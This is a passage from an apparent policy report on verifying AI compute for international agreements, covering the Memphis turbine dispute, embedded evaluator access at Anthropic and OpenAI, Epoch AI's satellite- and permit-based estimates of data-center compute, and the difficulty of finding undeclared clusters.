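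The city's mayor said only 15 of the turbines were running and the others were in storage. SELC then commissioned thermal images, which showed 33 giving off significant heat. Checking the mayor's claim required heat measurements because the first photographs could only show how many turbines there were.

According to FAS, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, so 35 was a clear violation. But SELC says xAI had no air permit for any of them and had applied in January 2025 to run 15 permanently. The official record fits SELC's account better, because the county's permit for 15 turbines dates from July 2, 2025. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues the permits, had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit during its first 364 days on site. The dispute was therefore about whether the turbines needed permits at all, which the photographs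 could not show.

They did put pressure on the company and the county. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP, represented by SELC, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. xAI began removing turbines, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from October 19. That is within the permitted number, but an image cannot show whether the turbines meet their emission limits.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea that turbines like these could avoid permits by counting as mobile equipment. By then, although the Memphis campaign had brought one site under regulation, xAI was using the same approach for Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines there that it said had no permits.

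The campaigners had advantages that someone monitoring an AI treaty might lack. The turbines stood outdoors, a public authority kept permit records, and a federal law let private groups sue. FAS notes that satellite images could also have revealed the turbines, but someone would still have needed a reason to look.

### Evaluators admitted by consent

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work on these terms. Anthropic said it offered this access because it could not publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious actors or competitors.

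*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes the terms under which Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

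METR had already been working inside Anthropic on a narrower question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work from August to October by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and test scores. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

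METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed with the central estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders who only counted chips would probably have missed the acceleration.

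Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement gave readers a rather different impression, though it was not false.

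Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it described in October. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and that METR did not request or receive access to try unreleased models itself.

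Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it needs good relations with companies, and that this affected how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also let companies withdraw from the exercise without public notice, so readers could not know whether any had. METR stands by its conclusions, but a bank examiner with legal powers would not have to make these compromises.

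OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

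Transluce, one of the four, makes much the same point about its own access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which calls the six-week arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant further requests, and can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most important ones to know about because outsiders cannot test them. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

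Contact with staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Still, evaluators are much less useful to a worried employee if they must involve the employer before talking.

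Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a four-month plan for six people to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits on its work.

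Evaluators admitted by a company can learn why its models are improving, which the aerial photographers in Memphis could not. But the company chooses the evaluators, controls much of the evidence and can end the arrangement. xAI had no such power over SELC's photographs, and anyone could count the turbines in them. A rival government that read METR's report would have to trust both METR's judgment and Anthropic's reasons for removing the evidence, so it might well prefer espionage to relying on public monitoring.

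## Estimating a data center's computing power from images and permits

Epoch AI estimates a data center's computing power from the equipment outside the building, which the public can photograph, as people did with the turbines in Memphis. It finds the site, identifies the cooling equipment and estimates how much heat that equipment can remove. It then works back from the heat to the electricity the computers use, and then to the chips. The method relies mainly on photographs in the early steps and increasingly on assumptions in the later ones.

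### Finding the site and recognising the equipment

Most searches for data centers start with text. Epoch AI finds leads in company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. One site can also lead to another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

Sometimes a lead gives only a city or county. To find Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through images of the county until it found a large area of freshly cleared land. It then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. When it can't find a site in images, it uses AI tools to search for a document with an address.

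From above, data centers and warehouses both look like big boxes with flat, pale roofs. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, and the generators are plainer boxes in a row. In the United States, the substation is usually an open grey slab with metal frames and cables. In China, it is often inside its own building, so an analyst who has only studied American sites might miss it. According to FAS, a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

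| Image resolution | What an analyst can see | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per pixel | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings | Dating the stages of construction |
| 50 centimetres or better | Generators, substations, gas turbines, large cooling towers | Recognising a data center |
| 30 centimetres or better | Small fans on individual cooling units | Estimating cooling capacity |

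The European satellite Sentinel-2 frequently supplies the coarsest of these images for free. Sharp, recent images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and the supplier may not be willing to sell them. Epoch AI buys existing images and also pays for satellites to take new ones. It sometimes adds drone video or thermal images, which help show whether a site is running.

Better thermal images may soon come from space as well. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. FAS expects this to be enough to distinguish the heat of individual buildings.

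### What permits add

Permits describe equipment that a company intends to install and that images can't show yet. An application for an air-quality permit usually lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

Adding up the generators' capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power, because owners often buy enough to carry the full load. But some owners buy much less, especially at the largest AI sites, which makes the estimate too low.

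Companies also change their plans after filing them. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local governments don't put permits online, and rules vary even more between countries. Without permits, it is hard to tell what a company plans to build beyond what is already under construction.

Companies sometimes publish figures themselves, which can be more precise than anything an outsider could work out but are not independent evidence. For example, Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene, Texas site where OpenAI's Stargate project is based, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report.

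Researchers who lack such figures often use floor area instead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) fills gaps in the power data with a machine-learning model whose inputs include a building's area and local climate. This may work well for ordinary data centers, but it is risky for AI data centers because modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, according to Cottier and Bye.

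Sources differ on which evidence is best. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks nine ways to estimate a site's power, with reported power first and chip counts near the bottom, below rack counts and floor area. Epoch AI, however, trusts a chip count more than its own cooling model. The reliability of a chip count probably depends heavily on whether it covers chips already in the building or chips the company hopes to buy.

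### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs include the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and how much floor space it takes up. The model gives the heat one unit can remove, and three formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

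Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that the fans also remove from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14. For servers that do not use Nvidia chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads combined, based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server.

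For example, one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The cooling model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. The IT power is somewhat lower than this total. The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, and 1.1 is a reasonable value for illustration.

Google uses its own chips, but suppose the building were full of Nvidia B200s in GB200 NVL72 servers. Nvidia's data sheet lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a server with 72 of these chips, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic that developers rarely use in large training runs. Halving it gives 5 × 10¹⁵, or 2.53 H100e. Each chip draws up to 1,200 watts. The calculation then runs:

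IT power = 210.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191.4 megawatts

Total facility power = 191.4 × 1.2 ≈ 230 megawatts

Number of chips = 191,400,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 91,650

Compute = 91,650 × 2.53 ≈ 232,000 H100e

A cooling overhead of 1.0 would raise the estimate to about 255,000 H100e, and 1.2 would lower it to about 212,000. The estimate is equivalent to roughly 825 watts per H100e, close to the 845 watts at Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten use a higher figure of about 1,000 watts of heat per H100e.

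The choice of chip affects the estimate more than the overhead does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 199,000 H100e from 237 megawatts of IT power, because it assumes several generations of Google's own chips. At that ratio, the example building would hold about 161,000 H100e. With the Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes at a site in Inner Mongolia, it would hold about 91,000. The same fourteen fans could therefore indicate 232,000 H100e or about 91,000, depending on which chips are inside, and satellite images don't show that.

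### How accurate the estimates have proved

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be far off even when an analyst counts every fan correctly. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can range from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

The best published check of Epoch AI's cooling model is a data center in Omaha. A permit for the building lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion turns this into about 212 megawatts of cooling, within 1% of the model's 210.5. The permit does not list how much heat the water carries, and the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. The match is good evidence that Epoch AI sized the towers correctly, but it does not test the later steps,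 which estimate chips from cooling capacity.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for both "near-perfect". In other cases, it has had to compare the model's results with other reference values, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of those values.

That range probably understates the model's error. The largest error was originally bigger, but Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly to fit the same reference data, and measured the 77–118% range afterward. A new site could therefore easily fall outside it. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

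A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI does not say whether this analysis used sites it had kept out of the tuning. If the figure is right, an estimate of 100 megawatts means there is an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

Estimates this accurate could catch a large violation of a compute cap but not a small one. Suppose a treaty limited each site to 100 megawatts of IT power, and errors were equally likely in either direction. An estimate of 71 megawatts would leave a 10% chance that the site was over the limit, and an estimate of 140 megawatts would leave a 10% chance that it was under. An estimate between those two figures would be a weak basis for an accusation. A cap on H100e would be even harder to check, because the analyst would also have to guess which chips the site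 uses.

Totals can be more accurate than single estimates. If 25 sites were the same size and their errors were independent, the estimate of their combined power would usually be within about 7% of the true value. But the errors are not fully independent, because if Epoch AI assumes the wrong cooling overhead, its estimates will be off in the same direction at nearly every site.

Several sources for one site are more useful than one, provided they do not all depend on the same assumption. Epoch AI had six for Abilene, some of them direct reports of power capacity and others based on its own cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147, near the bottom of the range, after judging which sources to trust.

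FAS made a similar check at xAI's first Colossus site. Satellite images showed a new substation about the same size as one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, so the new one probably added another 150. The utility's announcement that it would supply that much additional power supported this estimate. The cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which only weakly supports the published figure of 300.

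The worst error Epoch AI has described was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Researchers mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate and remove much more heat for their size. As a result, the model estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was absurdly high for a building of that size, but a 50% overestimate would be much easier to miss.

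The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence for them. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Epoch AI calculates the estimated cost it publishes for each site by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. The cost therefore provides no independent support for the power estimate, although people commonly cite it as evidence.

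### Telling when a site is running

A company may have reasons to announce progress early, and satellite images are a good way to detect this. FAS compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. The plan was for 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not yet finished the foundations.

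Eighteen days passed between that image and the announcement, but images from May and June still showed foundation work. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone who relied on the press release would have thought the site was months further along than it was.

The opening date also slipped. Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said an "initial project phase" would finish in December 2026. FAS considers the later date much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The Ajman images are strong evidence of the pace of construction, but FAS did not use them to estimate compute.

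Once the roof is on, analysts can see much less, so they look for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and moving fans. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smudges in the image.

Analysts have to judge how many fans must be moving before they count a building as operational. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* counts two of the site's buildings as operational because many fans show these smudges, a sign of movement, and there are cars at the entrances. The site's estimated capacity is 133 megawatts. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a few fans at one building also show smudges, but the estimated capacity is zero, and construction continues next door. Both decisions seem sensible, though another analyst might have credited Huntsville with some compute months earlier.

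### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method is not much use for checking an international agreement unless it works in China, where analysts have fewer permits to read and the chips are less familiar. The best-documented attempt there so far is an estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye found many cooling towers on the west and south buildings but few on the northern ones, so they concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. An estimate based on floor area alone would have treated all three zones alike. Huawei's own documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

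That left four buildings that looked complete, with room for 286 megawatts of IT power between them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that only 170 megawatts were in use, because only three of the buildings were operating and it assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development area. At that rate, all four buildings would use 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects when the fourth opens. If Huawei fills its buildings more completely than its neighbours do, the estimate is too low. With full racks, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of the 81,000 that Epoch AI estimates.

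The timeline shows that much of the work is waiting for better evidence. Epoch AI counted the first building as operational from June 11, 2025, when some of its fans were moving. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapour. Epoch AI waited to count it until May, when images showed moving fans and parked cars. It added a third building in August. For the fourth, it used a local government notice that Huawei had filed for completion in September, and allowed three months to install the servers.

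Images could not show which chips Huawei had installed, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has the computing power of about 0.76 H100e, and they estimated the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

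As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. That is plausible for a flagship site, but the check is weak because the sales figures are also estimates and were already used in the calculation.

The comparison with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is much more reliable than the estimate itself, because the gap is so large that an error of 50% or more in the Horinger figure would not change the conclusion that Colossus 2 is far larger. The 7% figure uses the capacity of 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave in August 2026. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e, so Horinger now has about 5.5% as much compute. Even at the top of the estimate's interval, it would have less than a tenth as much.

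Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100e, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. Comparing the two sites by electricity use alone would therefore put Horinger's computing power at nearly 14% of Colossus 2's and greatly overstate China's position.

Horinger also may not be the largest Chinese site. Cottier and Bye reviewed several others and thought that two, VNET's site in Ulanqab and another Huawei site in Wuhu, probably match or slightly exceed it.

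### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to FAS's summary of their argument, images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of the chips in a building. FAS replied that analysts can still use images to verify construction and visible equipment, and to make rough estimates of capacity. The researcher who wrote the FAS study had helped to annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so she was partly defending her own work.

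An outsider can usually estimate a data center's power capacity within a factor of 1.4, which is enough to rank the largest sites and follow their growth. Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic on this point, but power consumption remains difficult to estimate, as they said. Analysts can count cooling fans and sometimes see that they are moving, but not how fast. The same cooling equipment may also serve a full building or a half-empty one.

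For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Some of those estimates come from its own research on data centers. For example, it estimated which chips xAI owns by studying xAI's sites. Epoch AI excludes such estimates to avoid circular reasoning, but this leaves it with less evidence.

Owners' statements can fill the gap, but they are easy to misread. 404 Media quoted an early Epoch AI note on Colossus 2 estimating that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating, based partly on turbines that appeared to be connected and partly on Elon Musk's posts. What Nvidia calls a GB200 contains two B200 chips, so a figure like this could mean 110,000 or 220,000 B200s. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single B200s, and it cross-checks each case.

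Even a correct H100e figure measures only one aspect of performance. It suits training, but when a model answers users' questions, performance also depends heavily on the chips' memory and the connections between them. Two sites with equal H100e could therefore serve very different numbers of users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index from November 2026 that accounts for both memory and connections.

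### Owners, users and workloads

The company named on a permit may be a developer that owns the building but not the chips, and the owner of the chips may rent them to someone else. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, which has three known users: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Photographs don't show how they divide the capacity. Even for Google's own chips in Omaha, Epoch AI marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

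If a cap applies to a developer instead of a building, a company could stay under the limit at every site that carries its name while renting far more computing power elsewhere. Contracts, financial filings or insiders might reveal the rentals, but more satellite images would not.

Workloads are even harder to identify, because images don't show what the chips are computing. Measurements inside the building would help, although an operator could try to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart give an illustrative case in which chips run at 40% of their peak speed during training and 20% when serving users. A developer could disguise training as serving users by slowing it to 20%. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, but they think a state determined to break an agreement might accept the delay or the extra chips.

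## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

Analysts can measure a data center only after somebody has found it. Colossus 2 and Horinger were easy to find because their owners talked about them in public. A pause or a compute cap would require evidence that a country has no large clusters besides those it has declared, which is harder to get. No photograph can provide that evidence, so searchers can only look widely and, if they find nothing, judge how likely it is that they missed something.

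It depends on how likely they were to find a facility if there was one. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance q that a rival has an undeclared facility, and that a search would find it with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the chance becomes:

P(undeclared facility, given that nothing turned up) = q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an undeclared data center exists. If a search that had a 90% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 2%. If the search had only a 30% chance of detecting it, the chance falls only to about 15%. Searchers therefore need to know their false negative rate, which is the share of existing facilities that they miss.

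### Narrowing the ground

Searchers usually begin with some clue other than satellite images to narrow the area. FAS considers satellite images "not well suited" to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one can look too ordinary to notice unless the analyst already knows roughly where it is.

Freshly cleared land is one clue to an undeclared data center. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* advertised a public training session in February 2026 on free software for processing satellite images. The slides compare Sentinel-2 images, taken a year apart, of a 6 km by 6 km square in North Carolina (Center for Progressive Reform, 2026). At 10 metres per pixel, the square contains 360,000 pixels. A building that could hold a cluster of 10,000 H100e, at about 2,000 square metres, would cover about 20 pixels.

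Covering all of Xinjiang, in western China, would take about 46,000 such squares. A computer could compare that many, but most cleared land becomes something other than a data center, such as housing or warehouses, so somebody has to examine each candidate. The method also misses chips that a company installs in an existing building.

Power lines are another clue. Scher and colleagues note that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and that public satellite images show the lines feeding other sites that use similar amounts, such as aluminium smelters. They suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to confirm that nobody has turned it into a data center.

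Electricity records could reveal smaller sites, since AI chips draw a high, steady load. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that paper mills and chip factories do too. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. Utilities would also have to share their records, which would not cover power that a site generates for itself.

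Business records are often the best lead. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that American power projects appear in public queues, but there is no such queue for data centers, and developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. Baker and colleagues observe that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and private records could expose a hidden site.

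### Tenders and images in Xinjiang

A Bloomberg investigation in July 2025 combined documents with images. Reporters went through investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and found plans for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules bar from sale to China. Most of the chips were meant for one complex in Yiwu county, Xinjiang, where construction was under way.

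Bloomberg learned from the documents where to look and what the companies wanted to buy. Images could confirm that buildings were going up, but neither the images nor the documents could show that the chips had arrived. American officials thought at the time that China had only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, so many of the plans may have been largely aspirational.

The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can find large projects in a remote part of China. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a secret project, because these companies had put their plans on record. The military would probably not name the chips it wanted in a public call for bids.

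### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It compares the compute at the sites it has listed with a worldwide total based on its estimates of chip sales. If the database's own total is right, there are about 117 H100e elsewhere for every 100 at a listed site, with a 90% interval of 27 to 233.

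Most of that compute is probably not hidden. Epoch AI mainly lists data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, and it generally adds the largest first, with a lower threshold for sites outside the United States. It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks likely. An older data center, or one of 40 megawatts in Ohio, could therefore be missing even if its owner advertises it. Epoch AI also warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

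Some sites are missing because nobody has researched them yet. Epoch AI's list grew from 75 sites in early August 2026 to 99 in December, and most of the 24 additions were probably never secret. But coverage rose by only two percentage points between September and December, perhaps because companies were installing new chips elsewhere almost as fast as researchers were adding sites.

For the same reasons, 46% is not the chance of finding a hidden data center, which is close to 100% for a gigawatt site in Texas and may be close to zero for a small site that a government wants to hide.

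A second list, compiled independently, would give a better idea of how many sites searchers miss. Suppose one team lists 99 sites and another lists 80, and 60 appear on both. The first team has found 60 of the second team's 80 sites, or 75%. If its 99 sites are also 75% of all sites, the total is about 132. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. But the method assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Sites that their owners have hidden well would be missing from both lists, and the true total would then be higher than 132.

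### Sixteen chips and fifty megawatts

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, including overheads, or 1,200 watts each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave a set of 16 H100s unmonitored. At 1,200 watts each, those chips need about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes. The sites that FAS considers easier to see in public images start at 50 to 100 megawatts, which is 2,600 to 5,200 times as much power.

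The limit is so low because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it has enough time. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take, at peak speed, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training runs. It also shows how useful Scher and colleagues think three methods would be for checking another country, though they did not base these ratings on tests.

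| Cluster size (H100e) | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful |
| 100 | 120 kW | 4 months | No rating | No rating | Very useful |
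| 16 | 19 kW | 2 years | No rating | No rating | Very useful |

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites stop being useful for finding smaller clusters because the cooling equipment looks ordinary. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so several beside a building of 2,000 square metres look odd. A cluster of 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

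There are also more candidates to check at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Neither count includes the ordinary buildings that searchers might mistake for data centers.

The data centers that a treaty must cover are likely to become harder to detect by satellite. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given capability would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 100 megawatts today would need 10 megawatts in about eighteen months.

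A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centers. Each site would need only about 6 megawatts, and they think a state set on breaking an agreement would accept a 30% increase in cost. But more sites also give searchers more chances to find one. If they had a 10% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 1% chance per site, that would fall to 18%.

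### Infrared images

Infrared images might reveal a large data center, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A data center using ten megawatts in a building of 2,000 square metres produces 5,000 watts of heat per square metre, about five times the intensity of full sunlight. Sixteen H100s in the same building would add less than 10 watts per square metre. Much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, so the roof may be much cooler than one would expect from these figures.

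Heat is better evidence that a known data center is running than that an unknown building contains AI chips. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promotes infrared images to investors as independent proof that a data center has started operating. SatVu sells those images, so its claims need outside testing. Other industries also give off heat, including cryptocurrency mining, as the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows. An analyst who saw only the heat could easily mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data center.

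### Automated detection

A large country has too many buildings to inspect by eye, so researchers have tried to train software to find data centers. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016) used images from the American Landsat satellites to train programs to distinguish data centers from other sites.

The most relevant error rates come from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten, who analysed the classifier in July 2026, use this result to support their view that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts.

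That relies heavily on a single analysis, as the paper acknowledges. A perfect score on a small sample is also limited evidence. A classifier that found all 30 large sites in a test, for example, could still miss as many as 10% of such sites in general. The test would also include only sites that researchers already know about, while the sites that matter most to a treaty are those whose owners have tried to hide them.

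False alarms could be an even bigger problem. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 500 of which are data centers, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. That would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 20 for every real data center. Analysts could dismiss many of them with sharper images or business records, but the images cost hundreds of dollars or more each, so buying one for every false alarm would cost millions.

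These problems probably explain why Koopmanschap and Barten are much more optimistic than FAS, which describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual. A program that is good at recognising a data center in a picture may still be of little use for searching a whole country.

### Chip accounts that do not balance

Searchers can also start from the chips. If they know how many exist and can trace most of them to their owners, the untraced chips limit how much compute anyone could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, of which it has traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these and leave roughly a million unexplained.

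They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips, if they were as powerful as H100s, would be equivalent to about two-thirds of Colossus 2, or to 100 clusters of 10,000. But unexplained chips may be in universities, warehouses or scrapyards rather than in a hidden cluster.

Estimates for China are less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and reached a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That interval is wide enough to hide two data centers the size of Colossus 2. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, came to nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if its figure were accurate to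 much better than a factor of ten.

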